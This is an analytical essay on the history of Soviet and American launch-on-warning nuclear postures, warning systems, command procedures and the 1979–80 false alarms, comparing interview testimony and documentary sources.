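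The Soviet Union spent heavily on large multiple-warhead missiles in fixed silos while building a warning system. Western analysts considered the missiles vulnerable, so almost all of them concluded that Soviet leaders must plan either to strike first or to launch on warning. But in the 1970s American missiles were not accurate enough to disarm the Soviet Union, and Podvig says Soviet planners were confident that a significant fraction of their ICBMs would survive. If he is right, the planners were not yet worried about vulnerability in the way the analysts assumed.

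Soviet planners also needed fewer weapons to survive than American planners did, because they wanted to be sure of hitting relatively few targets. Podvig cites a Soviet document in which the military expected only about 15 per cent of its mobile launchers to survive an attack, but counted on those to destroy 80 targets in the United States. This is good evidence that heavy losses would not have ruled out retaliation. It is weaker evidence about the 1970s, because the Soviet Union did not deploy mobile ICBMs in large numbers until the 1980s.

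Tactical warning was also less important to Soviet planners because they expected a "period of tensions" lasting hours or days before anyone used nuclear weapons. That would give them time to raise the alert level and protect the forces. They were relying on strategic warning, whereas the American option depended on tactical warning. They could not have prepared this way if the first sign of war had been a surprise attack.

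### From alarm to launch order

The commission's choice required a command system that could send orders during or after a nuclear attack. Its designers also aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. Podvig has reconstructed how the finished system was supposed to work.

In peacetime, the equipment physically could not carry out a launch order. When sensors reported an attack, the warning system labelled the alarm by size, for example as "a single target", "a group of targets" or "a massive launch". Officers at the early-warning army's command centre, and possibly at the Air Defence Forces' command centre, evaluated the report and passed it to the General Staff. Some alarms may have gone up the chain automatically, followed by the officers' assessment.

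If the General Staff judged the alarm valid, its duty officer set up a conference call with the political and military leaders over the secure Kavkaz network. The call probably had to include the General Secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. Podvig is almost certain that the General Secretary could not order a launch alone.

If the leaders agreed to act, they sent the preliminary command from terminals called Cheget, the Soviet "nuclear suitcases". The command connected the system so that a launch order could reach the missiles, but it did not launch them. Leaders could therefore send it on fairly weak evidence.

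The General Staff then waited for proof, which it expected from sensors that detected nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. The leadership could issue the launch order only after that, and it could still decide against retaliating. Podvig thinks Soviet leaders might have treated a single missile, or even a single explosion, as an accident.

If Soviet leaders waited, they risked dying before they could give the order. To deal with this, the preliminary command also authorised at least one reserve command post to order a launch if its officers established that nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet territory and that both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post were gone. The officers could then use Perimeter, a system of command missiles that would broadcast the launch order to individual silos, bypassing every headquarters in between.

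A Soviet leader who feared losing the ability to retaliate could send the preliminary command and wait, much as the United States sent bombers up on an alarm and required a further order before they attacked. Leaders could take either step within minutes without starting a war. On this account, the false alarms of 1983 and 1995 were less dangerous than people usually suppose. But the preliminary command carried a risk, because it gave officers at a reserve post conditional authority to launch. If an accidental explosion had coincided with a failure of communications with Moscow, those officers would have had to work out what had happened.

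In the early 1980s the Soviet Union began preparing to retaliate while an attack was still under way, in what it called an *otvetno-vstrechnyy udar*, or retaliatory-meeting strike. Engineers hardened the missiles and their electronics so that an ICBM could take off even after warheads had hit neighbouring silos. By Podvig's account, the strike still had to wait for explosions. The main change was that the missiles could launch sooner after them.

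The expensive hardening programme supports Podvig's reading. A country that expected to launch its missiles before the first impact would have had less reason to build them to fly through the effects of nuclear explosions. Still, a cautious planner might have paid for such protection in case the warning failed or the leaders hesitated.

### The generals' evidence

Several of the BDM interviews support Blair's reading. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) reports that Soviet political leaders came to insist on making retaliation possible, with harder silos and better warning and command systems. Defence leaders meanwhile put more emphasis on launching on warning, and pre-emption remained an option until Leonid Brezhnev renounced it in 1980.

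Danilevich is the most important witness on this side. He served on the General Staff from 1964 to 1990 and directed the group that wrote its top-secret manual on strategy. He told Hines and colleagues that after pre-emption was dropped, around 1980, two options remained. One was ordinary retaliation, after the country had been hit. The other was the retaliatory-meeting strike, which he defined as a launch "based on data from" the warning systems. He added that it was too late for this kind of strike once explosions had revealed the attack. In Podvig's account, however, the same Russian term describes a launch that must wait for explosions.

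Danilevich also said that the first sensors could not detect launches reliably, so the option had to wait for over-the-horizon radars, satellites and automated controls that could process the data in seconds. His account, in which new sensors led planners to adopt a faster way to fire, is close to the absorption claim. But Podvig's evidence indicates that the over-the-horizon radars never performed the role Danilevich gave them. In the same interview, Danilevich also gave two dates for the emergence of the retaliatory-meeting strike, first a turning point between 1973 and 1975 and later the end of the decade. The second date fits the satellite timeline better.

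Korobushin, who had been responsible for the Rocket Forces' control systems, told Hines and colleagues that the main objective had been a system "capable of launching as soon as launches were detected", and that he believed they had achieved it. He took the system's speed and its cost, billions of roubles, as proof that the Soviet Union was preparing only for a retaliatory-meeting strike. But a commander who meant to wait for the first explosions would need the same speed, since he would have even less time to save the remaining missiles. Korobushin's testimony is therefore good evidence of what the equipment could do, but weaker evidence of when leaders intended to use it.

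Viktor Surikov, who had spent more than thirty years building and testing missiles and related systems, disagreed with everyone else. In 1993 he told Hines and colleagues that the basic Soviet posture was pre-emption. He said the leaders who understood the systems did not believe the missiles, communications and controls could survive an attack and respond effectively. He considered the retaliatory-meeting strike a much less attractive fallback because it meant letting the United States launch its arsenal.

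Surikov was well placed to know how unreliable the equipment was, but less well placed to know the war plans. Danilevich, who did know them, said that pre-emption had disappeared from all theoretical studies and exercises. Surikov may have been describing what he thought a sensible leader would do.

Podvig's most important informant was Gennady Khromov, who worked for the commission that oversaw Soviet military industry. Khromov said that the Soviet Union never relied on launch on warning and that riding out an attack remained the primary option, partly because it gave leaders more time.

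| Witness | Where he had worked | Main Soviet response, as he described it | What confirmed the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danilevich | General Staff | By the 1980s, retaliatory-meeting strike or ride-out | Data from the warning systems |
| Korobushin | Strategic Rocket Forces | Retaliatory-meeting strike | Radar, about 14 minutes before impact |
| Surikov | Missile research institute | Pre-emption, with the retaliatory-meeting strike as a fallback | He gave no details |
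| Khromov | Military-Industrial Commission | Ride-out, supported by the retaliatory-meeting strike | Nuclear explosions on Soviet territory |

The other evidence for launch on warning is weaker. Georgi Arbatov, who directed the Moscow institute that studied the United States, and Vladimir Semenov, who led the Soviet delegation at SALT, both raised the idea in 1969–70. Neither can have been describing a mature capability, because the first two warning radars did not enter service until August 1970 and, by Korobushin's account, the Soviet Union had no missiles suited to a retaliatory-meeting strike until the mid-1970s. The remarks show that the idea was circulating in Moscow, but that also fits Podvig's account, in which officials considered it and rejected it. Soviet officials also had a reason to mention it to Americans, who might then doubt that an attack on the silos would work.

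Alexei Kosygin, the prime minister from 1964 to 1980, seems to have opposed launch on warning. Burr and Savranskaya cite Soviet testimony from a 1994 conference that he "very categorically prohibited to even discuss that question". This counts against an early policy of launch on warning, though the ban suggests that someone wanted one. The ban also doesn't show what the General Staff planned after he left office, around the time Danilevich said the new option replaced pre-emption.

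American intelligence judged that 70 per cent of Soviet ICBMs could launch in about three minutes, which is consistent with Korobushin's figure of sixty seconds for the missile alone. The estimate shows that the force could act quickly on an order, which Podvig does not dispute. But analysts could not tell from this readiness whether the order would come after a radar report or only after an explosion.

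### How far to trust the interviews

Hines and colleagues acknowledged that many of the Soviet officials disliked tape recorders and found the questions uncomfortable, so the interviewers sometimes rephrased questions or prompted the speaker with provocative statements. Some records are transcripts, while others come from notes or from the interviewer's memory soon afterwards. The 1992 interviews in which Danilevich discussed the retaliatory-meeting strike were taped, but the records of those with Korobushin and Surikov come from notes, so their exact wording is less reliable.

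The interviews conflict on whether the Soviet Union had an automatic launch system. Korobushin told the interviewers that it had one called Dead Hand, which officers would switch on only in a crisis. If light, radioactivity and blast pressure showed that an attack had occurred, the system would launch the command missiles without anyone pressing a button. Surikov said that he and his subordinates had designed such a trigger, but that Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, had rejected it on the advice of Korobushin himself. Danilevich said that the Soviet Union explored such systems but halted their development as too dangerous and unreliable.

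At least one of these senior men was wrong about something he should have known. Podvig agrees with Surikov and Danilevich that the system never operated automatically. He cites Soviet documents from the 1980s in which officials discussed activating an automatic mode during a "threatening period" and telling the enemy they had done so. The idea did not get enough support from the leadership. Perimeter existed, but on this evidence a person still had to decide to use it.

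The interviewers' translations are another problem, because Hines and his colleagues equated the retaliatory-meeting strike with launch under attack, a term that American officials used in more than one sense. A Soviet officer could agree that his country had planned such a strike without saying whether the missiles would leave before the first impact. Danilevich's testimony is valuable because he specified the timing, and his definition supports Blair's view.

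Podvig's evidence has similar limits, and he has changed his mind. In 1994 he wrote that the Soviet Union acquired a launch-on-warning capability in 1982, when it connected the Oko satellites to its command system, and he treated the option as a significant part of both countries' strategies. By 2003 he was writing that the Soviet warning system "was never intended to provide genuine launch-on-warning capability". In handwritten notes on the Russian edition of a book Podvig had edited, Khromov pointed out that Soviet planners had defined their options differently from the book, which had borrowed much of its terminology from American debates.

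Podvig reasonably revised his view after hearing from Khromov, an insider, but the claim that a Soviet launch required explosions still rests on a few people's word. Besides Khromov, Podvig cites a book by Valery Yarynich, a retired officer of the Rocket Forces. Khromov worked on the industrial side and may have known no more about the General Staff's plans than Danilevich did. The design of the preliminary command does not settle the matter either. Podvig acknowledges that the leadership could technically have sent the preliminary command and then a launch order on warning data alone, although he thinks this would have been extremely risky.

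The two sides therefore largely agree on capability. By the end of 1982 the Soviet Union could probably have launched many of its ICBMs on warning of an American ICBM attack, but it was much less likely to manage this against missiles launched from submarines or from Europe. Danilevich's testimony makes it likely that the General Staff planned for such a launch in the 1980s. Podvig makes the better case that the Soviet Union did not depend on launch on warning, because it had invested in surviving an attack, needed less from the forces that survived, and gave its leaders a step they could take before committing themselves.

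It is harder to know how the leaders would have behaved. Danilevich recalled a 1972 exercise in which officers gave Brezhnev a button to launch missiles with dummy warheads. Brezhnev turned pale, his hand trembled, and he repeatedly asked the defence minister to assure him that pressing it would have no real consequences. Danilevich said the political leadership did not take part in another such exercise. The leaders would therefore have had little practice at ordering a nuclear war within ten minutes, even if the General Staff's written plans required it.

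### Russian doctrine since 2020

The Soviet Union did not explain these procedures to the United States. Russian leaders have said more in public but have done little to clear up the ambiguity. In October 2018 President Putin said that Russia's concept was the retaliatory-meeting strike, which he described as striking back once Russia's warning system had established that missiles were heading for its territory. This description is much closer to Danilevich's definition than to Khromov's.

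Russia's June 2020 doctrine allows nuclear use on "reliable data" about a ballistic missile launch against Russia or its allies. In November 2024 the government added reliable data on "the massive launch (take-off) of air and space attack means", so the warning no longer has to concern ballistic missiles. Podvig accepts that these passages clearly indicate the possibility of launching on warning data alone.

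The texts are better evidence of Russia's declared position than of its operations. They state when the government claims a right to use nuclear weapons, but not how many sensors must agree before the data count as reliable, or whether the General Staff would still wait for an explosion after the leadership had sent the preliminary command.

Podvig infers from the unchanged geography that the basic procedures are probably still those of the Soviet period. One of his earlier forecasts about the system was wrong. In 2003, when Russia had only two working warning satellites, he saw "virtually no chance" that the network would ever recover enough to support launch on warning, but Russia has since invested heavily in rebuilding it. New radars and satellites can close gaps in coverage and reduce false alarms, but a radar on Russian soil still cannot detect an approaching warhead much earlier than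 its predecessor did.

Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general, wrote in an article published by the Carnegie Moscow Center (2015) that there was "absolutely no reason to believe" that Russia or the United States had discarded the launch-on-warning strike. He urged the two presidents to abandon it together and to stop holding exercises for it. His appeal suggests that Russian forces were still practising such launches in 2015, though exercises cannot show how much proof a Russian president would demand before ordering a real launch.

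## Did better warning cause the change, or did vulnerable missiles?

The United States began using radar to watch for Soviet missiles in 1960, but its war plan had no option designed for launching on radar warning until 1979. That gap makes it hard to argue that warning alone produced the option. Fear that American missiles would be destroyed before launch fits the dates better, though not perfectly. There was also pressure to launch early because the war plans listed targets that the Air Force wanted to hit within minutes, and because the command posts might not have survived long enough to order retaliation later.

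A cause is necessary if the change would not have happened without it, and sufficient if it would have brought about the change on its own. The American record can be divided into four periods, each with a different combination of warning and vulnerability.

| Period | Warning of an ICBM attack | State of the American missiles | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–63 | None at first, then about 15 minutes | Early Atlas missiles exposed and slow to launch | Advisers suggested firing early; officials preferred silos |
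| 1964–70 | 15 minutes, with a less reliable 23–25 from 1968 | Minuteman mostly safe in its silos | No option, though Strategic Air Command wanted one by 1968 |
| 1971–74 | Up to nearly 30 minutes | Silos still thought safe, but perhaps not for long | Crews practised launch on warning, by Bruce Blair's account |
| 1975–79 | Nearly 30 minutes | Accurate multiple-warhead Soviet missiles entering service | The option entered the war plan |

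In the first period the missiles were vulnerable and warning was poor. Some officials were interested in firing early, but the government responded mainly by building missiles that could survive an attack. The third period is the best test of the absorption claim, since the satellites had arrived and the silos were not yet in danger. If Blair remembers correctly, crews were already rehearsing a way to use the extra warning time. But by then officials had been worrying about the silos for years, so even this period does not show what effect better warning would have had without that worry.

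According to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2016), warning had one effect much earlier, when radar warning and missiles that could launch quickly together allowed the United States to put land-based missiles on alert from 1962. A country can launch on warning only if its missiles are on alert. But it can also wait to fire alert missiles if they are in strong silos, so the 1962 alert did not commit the United States to firing early.

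### The SS-9 and the silos

The Pentagon began looking for alternatives to fixed silos in the mid-1960s, when it seemed that improving technology would eventually make any fixed target vulnerable. According to the Department of Defense's *ICBM Basing Options* (1980), the search became more urgent when the Soviet Union deployed the SS-9, a missile that American officials believed was aimed at the Minuteman launch control centers. Each center normally controlled ten missiles, so an attacker could try to stop 1,000 missiles from launching by hitting 100 targets. As a precaution, the United States had aircraft that could launch the missiles if the centers were lost.

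To threaten the silos themselves, the Soviet Union needed more warheads and better accuracy. In 1971 a committee chaired by Henry Kissinger agreed that it would be able to destroy the Minuteman force, but members disagreed about when. According to the National Security Archive's account of the meeting, the Defense Department's worst case was the mid-1970s, while intelligence analysts expected no problem until later in the decade, and then only if the SS-9 received accurate, independently aimed warheads. Some members also asked how American leaders would behave in a crisis if they thought much of their force was vulnerable.

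By early 1980 Harold Brown was predicting that a fairly small part of the Soviet ICBM force would put most of the silos at risk "within a year or two". *Insuring Survivability* (1980), a Heritage Foundation paper, quotes his warning that planners had to assume a surprise attack could destroy the land-based missiles in a very short time. The launch-under-attack option had entered the war plan a few months before.

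Critics thought the danger existed mainly in calculations, for reasons Medalia set out for Congress in 1981. An attacker would want to aim two warheads at each silo, from different missiles in case one failed. That meant coordinating roughly 2,000 warheads so that early explosions did not destroy later arrivals. The attacker could never rehearse the whole operation, and neither country had flown an ICBM over the North Pole, where small irregularities in Earth's gravity might push warheads off course.

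The Air Force answered that two decades of satellite measurements and flight tests had dealt with most of these errors. Supporters of a new missile added that deterrence depended on what Soviet leaders believed they could do, whether or not they were right. That argument makes the problem harder to date. If a forecast of vulnerability was enough to worry planners, it could start to shape American forces a decade before the Soviet Union had the weapons to justify the worry.

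Medalia also reported that an attacker would have to fear an American launch on warning. Launching early was therefore both a proposed solution to the missiles' vulnerability and one of the reasons to doubt that they were vulnerable.

### Targets that had to be hit quickly

From the start of the Soviet nuclear programme, American planners had marked some Soviet installations as "time urgent", including air defences, nuclear command centres, air bases and missile bases. The Archive argues that launch on warning and launch under attack were both ways to launch ICBMs fast enough to destroy these targets.

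The list of time-urgent targets tended to grow. In 1964 the Air Force expected reconnaissance satellites to find more of them, and its secretary, Eugene Zuckert, asked for 1,200 Minuteman missiles to cover them. Robert McNamara held the force at 1,000, partly because missiles with several warheads would soon be able to hit more targets. Better intelligence thus gave the Air Force a reason to want more fast missiles. Later, with better warning, it could launch those missiles before an attack destroyed them.

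Speed was much less useful in retaliation than these plans implied. In *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Richard Garwin* (1987), Garwin, a physicist and longtime government adviser, pointed out that a Soviet leadership that had struck first would have its remaining missiles ready to launch under attack. An American ICBM would take half an hour to reach them. Soviet crews probably needed only a few minutes to launch, so they could empty the silos long before it arrived, even if the United States fired ten minutes sooner.

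Hitting missile bases quickly makes most sense for a country that shoots first. The time-urgent list therefore helps to explain why the Air Force valued ICBMs, which were faster than bombers and, in 1980, more accurate than submarine missiles. But the list was in use by the early 1960s, long before launch under attack became an option. It also did not determine the targets for launch under attack, since a 1978 Pentagon study recommended several kinds of targets other than missile silos.

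### Giving orders after an attack

A president who waited out an attack before retaliating would need working communications as well as surviving missiles. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment examined those communications in *Command, Control, and Communications*, a chapter of its study of the MX, the ICBM meant to follow Minuteman. It found that an attack could destroy landlines, large radio stations and fixed command centres. A nuclear explosion above the atmosphere could also create an electric field of up to 50,000 volts per metre across much of the country, damaging equipment far from any blast. High-frequency radio might be unusable for hours. Only links through aircraft and satellites would be certain to remain.

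This was a serious argument against counting on ride-out, but the Office thought engineers could do a lot about the problem. No single link could be made safe, but an attacker would need more time and more weapons to cut several links that failed in different ways. A launch order could also be very short. Twenty binary digits would allow 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible messages, and even a slow radio link could carry one quickly. An order for an attack not planned in advance would need a much faster link.

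A command system that could carry short orders after an attack would have let the president wait, but the president would have had to choose from a prepared list. Launching under attack had the same limit. The Department of Defense wrote that the missiles would have to be aimed at special targets beforehand, because there would be no time to retarget them in response to what the Soviet Union had done.

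Fragile command posts gave planners a reason to want an early launch, but also a reason to doubt that it would work. In the Pentagon's 3.5-minute scenario, an attack from the sea could cut off the launch order before anyone sent it. The Department of Defense also shared William Odom's worry that Soviet forces would attack the sensors first.

### Other ways to protect the missiles

If vulnerability left no choice but to launch early, the alternatives must have been unworkable. In 1980 the Department of Defense described thirty options, including launch under attack. Others included putting missiles on trains, dirigibles or ships on inland waterways, and dropping them from aircraft.

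Harder silos were the most familiar remedy, but they could not keep up with improving missile accuracy for long. The Department calculated that a one-megaton explosion would destroy targets built to withstand 1,000 pounds per square inch over about three-tenths of a square mile, a circle with a radius of roughly 500 metres. Close to a nuclear explosion, peak pressure falls approximately with the cube of the distance, so halving that radius would require a silo about eight times as strong. Soviet designers could cancel that improvement by halving the missile's average miss distance.

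President Carter chose to hide the missiles. Under his plan, 200 MX missiles would move among 4,600 shelters, so that Soviet planners would not know which shelters were occupied. Each missile carried ten warheads, and the sum was supposed to discourage an attack:

4,600 Soviet warheads, at one per shelter, to destroy 200 × 10 = 2,000 American warheads

This calculation depended on the number of shelters. By September 1981 the leading proposal was for 100 missiles in 1,000 shelters, and an attacker could then destroy 1,000 warheads by using 1,000 of its own. Medalia judged that this version had very poor prospects against a determined attack. Even the full system would fail if the Soviet Union built enough warheads or learned which shelters held the missiles.

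Aircraft could also carry the MX. In 1974 the Air Force had dropped a Minuteman from a C-5 transport and fired the missile's engine. Analysts expected about nine-tenths of such a force to survive most attacks if it had good warning and took off immediately. Warning time could therefore protect the missiles without requiring anyone to start a nuclear war. But bombers relied on the same warning, so one warning failure could disable both forces, and the missile aircraft would eventually have to land. Keeping them in the air continuously could cost $91 billion over ten years of operation.

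One of the stranger proposals would have let leaders call off a missile attack after launch, as they could with bombers. On warning, rockets in the old silos would put their warheads into orbit. Leaders could then take up to fifteen days to decide whether to bring them down on Soviet targets or drop them in the ocean. The Department of Defense saw that this might allow time to find out what the enemy intended. But it also saw that Soviet officers might mistake the launch for an attack, that recovering the warheads would be difficult, and that a 1967 treaty prohibited nuclear weapons in space.

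The simplest alternative was to depend on submarines. *Small Submarine Basing of MX*, another chapter of the Office's study, attributes their high chance of survival to the enormous areas of ocean in which they can hide. By 1980 the United States had about 650 missiles at sea, along with some 350 B-52 bombers. The Pentagon agreed that these forces could still retaliate if the ICBMs were lost. It wanted to keep the ICBMs anyway, because three kinds of weapon would be harder for Soviet forces to defeat and giving one up might look weak.

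Other interests favoured basing the MX on land. Congress had already decided in 1976 that it must be. The Air Force opposed putting it on small submarines, and the Navy was reluctant to take it, perhaps because it might compete with the new Trident submarines. West German officials warned that they could hardly accept American missiles in their country if the United States would not accept the MX on its own soil.

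President Reagan abandoned the shelters, and from 1986 the Air Force put fifty MX missiles into old Minuteman silos. An attacker using two warheads per silo could destroy 500 American warheads with 100. Officials who cared above all about survival would probably not have put their most valuable missiles there. Medalia had pointed out in 1981 that MX missiles in silos would need an antimissile defence to survive "unless MX were launched under attack". The option of launching under attack may therefore have made it easier to accept a new missile in a vulnerable place, as well as protecting missiles that were already vulnerable.

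### The argument over a cheap remedy

Launch under attack looked attractive beside these plans because it required no shelters, land or new missile. Garwin asked in *International Security* in the winter of 1979–80 whether the tactic could make up for Minuteman's vulnerability. According to the Archive, he saw it as a way to strengthen deterrence.

The advocates whom Medalia described argued that a large, coordinated American strike would be harder for Soviet antimissile defences to stop than a ragged strike by the missiles that survived an attack. They argued that it would also open more gaps in Soviet air defences for bombers and allow more submarine missiles to stay in reserve for bargaining. They saw little point in spending billions to gain a few minutes if fixed missiles could not survive for long anyway.

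Fred Iklé, who had opposed launch on warning in Ford's National Security Council, attacked it in *The Washington Post* in June 1980 under the headline "The Growing Risk of War by Accident". He argued that the demand for speed was itself dangerous, because a government that wanted to be certain of launching within minutes would have to practise constantly and loosen its safeguards. This objection is stronger than one about faulty sensors because it would apply even if the sensors were excellent. Science for the People reports that the physicist Herbert York raised a related concern in 1969. He thought launch on warning was technically possible but feared the response it would trigger to a small or accidental Soviet attack, as well as to a false alarm.

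The two sides sometimes estimated the cost of different things. In 1980 the Department of Defense rated launch under attack as available immediately at no additional cost. It called the option "a good tactic for us to maintain" but "a poor strategy to depend on solely", citing the risk of a catastrophic false alarm. The Office of Technology Assessment's *MX Missile Basing* (1981) considered what the country would need in order to rely on early launch for its new missile. Medalia reports that the Office estimated the better sensors and communications at several billion dollars, with most of them ready only at the end of the decade.

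Launch under attack was one of five arrangements that the Office found feasible, all with serious drawbacks. It was the only one in which command and communications determined the cost. It was cheap only for a government that treated it as a bluff or a last resort. A government that wanted to depend on it would have had to pay for much of the command system that riding out an attack also required. Even after that spending, the Office expected a "lingering fear" that the Soviet Union might defeat the system or that the system might fail disastrously.

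John Steinbruner of the Brookings Institution focused his criticism on command. In *Foreign Policy* in the winter of 1981–82, he warned that fifty nuclear weapons would probably be enough to stop the United States from directing its forces to any coherent purpose. His 1984 *Scientific American* article on launch under attack is one of several deeply critical assessments that the Archive lists from those years. If he was right about the fifty weapons, moving or hiding the MX would not have removed the pressure to launch early.

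### Britain, France and China

Britain had both vulnerable missiles and a warning radar, and it responded by moving its main deterrent to submarines. In April 1960 the government cancelled Blue Streak, a missile planned for fixed sites, partly because an attack could destroy it on the ground. The BMEWS station in England opened less than four years later. Soviet medium-range missiles were so close that people spoke of a "four-minute warning", and the Royal Air Force kept bombers ready to take off in that time. Polaris submarines took over the main deterrent role in 1969.

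British prime ministers leave sealed instructions on the submarines in case an attack destroys the government, so Britain does not have to launch early to make sure its commanders have orders. Britain is only a partial test, because it never had a silo-based force and thirty minutes to launch it.

France came closer to having vulnerable silos without good warning. From 1971 it kept eighteen intermediate-range missiles in silos on the Plateau d'Albion, but it had no warning satellites of its own. French strategists justified the missiles partly by arguing that destroying them would take an attack so large that it would leave no doubt France was at war, and France could then answer with its submarines. The government decided to close the silos in 1996. Neither France nor Britain aimed to disarm the Soviet Union, so neither needed, as the United States did, to hit hundreds of military sites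 quickly.

China is moving in the other direction. For decades it relied on a small force, much of it mobile or hidden, meant to retaliate after an attack. It has since built three large fields of missile silos while putting warning satellites into orbit. In its annual report on Chinese military power, published in December 2025, the Pentagon estimated that China had loaded missiles into more than 100 of the new silos. It also described Chinese work on an "early warning counterstrike", which it considers similar to launch on warning.

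The Chinese government has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, and it rejects the Pentagon's reports as exaggerated. But its own statements do not rule out an early launch. Its 2015 defence white paper listed better early warning and faster reaction among its aims for the nuclear force. A 2013 textbook from China's Academy of Military Science went further and said that China could launch after confirming that it had detected an enemy's missiles, but before they exploded, without breaking its no-first-use promise. The textbook suggests that Chinese officers had considered such a launch before most of the silos existed, though it is not an order to the missile forces.

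China added its new silos and warning sensors so close together in time that their order is weak evidence of which caused the other. China already had mobile missiles and submarines, so it did not need to put new missiles in fixed silos. Planners may have found silos more acceptable because they expected to have warning of an attack. That would be a version of the absorption claim in which better sensors make a government more willing to buy weapons that depend on them.

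### Which causes were necessary?

| Factor | Necessary for the American option of 1979? | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical warning | Yes, by definition | No: BMEWS operated for nineteen years before the option |
| Fear for the silos | Probably, though crews seem to have practised earlier | No: the Soviet Union chose to ride out attacks, and Britain moved to sea |
| Time-urgent targets | No: the option could have had other targets | No: they were in the plans by the early 1960s |
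| Weak command posts | No: the missiles gave planners reason enough | No: this weakness also made early launch unreliable |

Launch on warning requires warning, so the more useful question is how much warning a workable option needed. BMEWS left the president a few minutes at best, and satellites made the option practical against an ICBM attack. But having the satellites did not require anyone to adopt it, and the new option entered the SIOP eight years after the first useful DSP satellite.

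Warning and vulnerability together were not quite enough to cause the change; officials also had to insist on keeping ICBMs in fixed silos. The time-urgent targets and the politics of the three-part force help explain why they did. Once they had ruled out giving up the missiles, and while every safer way to base them was expensive or years away, launching early was one of the few remedies available immediately.

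This favours the vulnerable-missiles explanation over the strong form of the absorption claim, because extra warning time did not always lead to a launch option. The evidence is still consistent with a narrower claim, that planners will use extra warning time for prompt launch when they have vulnerable weapons they are unwilling to replace. War on the Rocks' *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option* still defends the policy mainly as a way to protect the ICBMs and discourage an attack on them.

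### Would leaders have struck first instead?

Defenders of launch on warning can accept all this and still argue that the alternative was worse. In a crisis, a leader with vulnerable missiles and no warning would have to either strike first or risk losing them. Sensors added a third option, launching on warning, which at least required evidence that the enemy had fired. The advocates in Medalia's report thought this would reassure Moscow, because Soviet leaders would see that the United States had no need to strike first if it could launch on warning.

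The argument can be written as a simple comparison. Let *q* be the leader's estimate of the chance that an attack is coming, *L* the extra harm from being struck first, and *C* the harm of starting a war that would not otherwise have happened. Striking first looks like the lesser evil when:

*q* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

If *C* is nine times *L*, the leader would have to be more than 90 per cent sure. If a chance to launch on warning cuts *L* in half, the threshold rises to about 95 per cent, so the defenders have a point. But if submarines and sound communications cut *L* to a tenth, it rises to about 99 per cent, and no one has to act on a sensor report. The numbers are invented, but the comparison shows that the reply is strongest for a country with no survivable forces, and the United States had Polaris submarines from 1960.

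Anyone who makes this reply also concedes much of the absorption claim, because they accept that the warning time was used for a faster launch and argue that this was its least dangerous use. Medalia's critics doubted that it was, because they expected Soviet leaders to fear that a false alarm in the United States would lead to the destruction of most of their ICBMs, and so to adopt launch on warning themselves. Launch on warning also did not replace pre-emption, which stayed in the American war plan.

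## What did warning time do for decision-makers during false alarms?

By October 1980, no alarm had brought an American president into a conference about a missile attack. Duty officers used the warning time to work out whether the attack was real before anyone had to ask for a decision. The known American and Soviet false alarms are the only direct evidence of what people do with those minutes.

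### Who heard about an alarm

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report to the Senate Armed Services Committee, describes three levels of telephone conference. In a missile display conference, duty officers at NORAD, Strategic Air Command, the Pentagon's command center and its backup in Maryland compared what they were seeing. A threat assessment conference added more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and started measures to protect the forces. A missile attack conference would have included the president, but nobody had ever called one.

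The officers had plenty of practice at the lowest level. In 1979 and the first half of 1980, they held 3,703 routine conferences, another 147 about detections that might have threatened North America, and only four threat assessment conferences. Assessment took up almost all of the decision window, which left less time for the president but also meant that the president was rarely needed.

### Three alarms in six months

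At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, two days after the launch-under-attack option entered the war plan, the Pentagon's command center called William Odom. One of three radars on the west coast had reported, with high confidence, a submarine-launched missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), Odom told Brzezinski that it was chilling to hear NORAD repeat its confidence in the system and "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes."

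The duty officer should technically have brought in Brzezinski, Harold Brown and General Jones. He held off because no second radar had detected the missile and its predicted time of impact was passing. The radar had detected part of a rocket falling out of orbit. Odom pointed out that the telephones could have connected Carter instantly, but that Carter would have had only uncertain data to act on. Within a week, Odom argued that tactical warning was too poor to support the new option.

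The next alarm, on 9 November, looked much worse. NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation got into the live warning display. Screens at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon showed the same mass attack. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979) gave Carter the Pentagon's explanation. Within sixty seconds, officials at both places had noticed signs that the attack was not real, and NORAD's staff began to notice them after about a minute. A threat assessment conference dismissed the alarm less than six minutes after the first alert.

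They could do this because the sensors also sent data directly to the command posts, bypassing NORAD's computer. The DSP satellites were working normally and had detected no launches. The radars had found no submarine missiles, although NORAD's display showed more than 200 on their way. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* also describes officers going back to the raw satellite data and checking with the radar stations.

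The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives a slightly longer timeline than Brown's, with three minutes of test data and eight minutes before NORAD was confident that no attack was under way. Brown may have measured the time to the conference's conclusion, while the Foundation may have measured the time to NORAD's formal assessment. By either measure, the alarm lasted about as long as the three to seven minutes Brzezinski believed a president would have for ordering retaliation.

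Meanwhile, NORAD sent up ten fighters, and the president's airborne command post took off from Andrews without the president or the secretary of defense. Accounts differ on whether the nuclear forces raised their alert level. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* reports that missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews went to their planes. IPS's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) reports that both forces went on full alert. Brown told Carter that no nuclear force had raised its alert level. Brown's version is more likely to be right. He had reason to reassure Carter, but his account was top secret, and in it he admitted mistakes over the fighters and the command post. Bomber crews did go to their planes during the alarms of June 1980, and later writers may have confused those alarms with this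 one.

The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes a version of the best-known story about these alarms from the memoirs of Robert Gates, a former member of Carter's National Security Council staff. In Gates's account, William Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States would have to hit back, but he decided to wait for confirmation of the launch and its targets before calling Carter. Odom called again to say that the number was 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call the president, Odom called a third time and said that the other warning systems had detected nothing.

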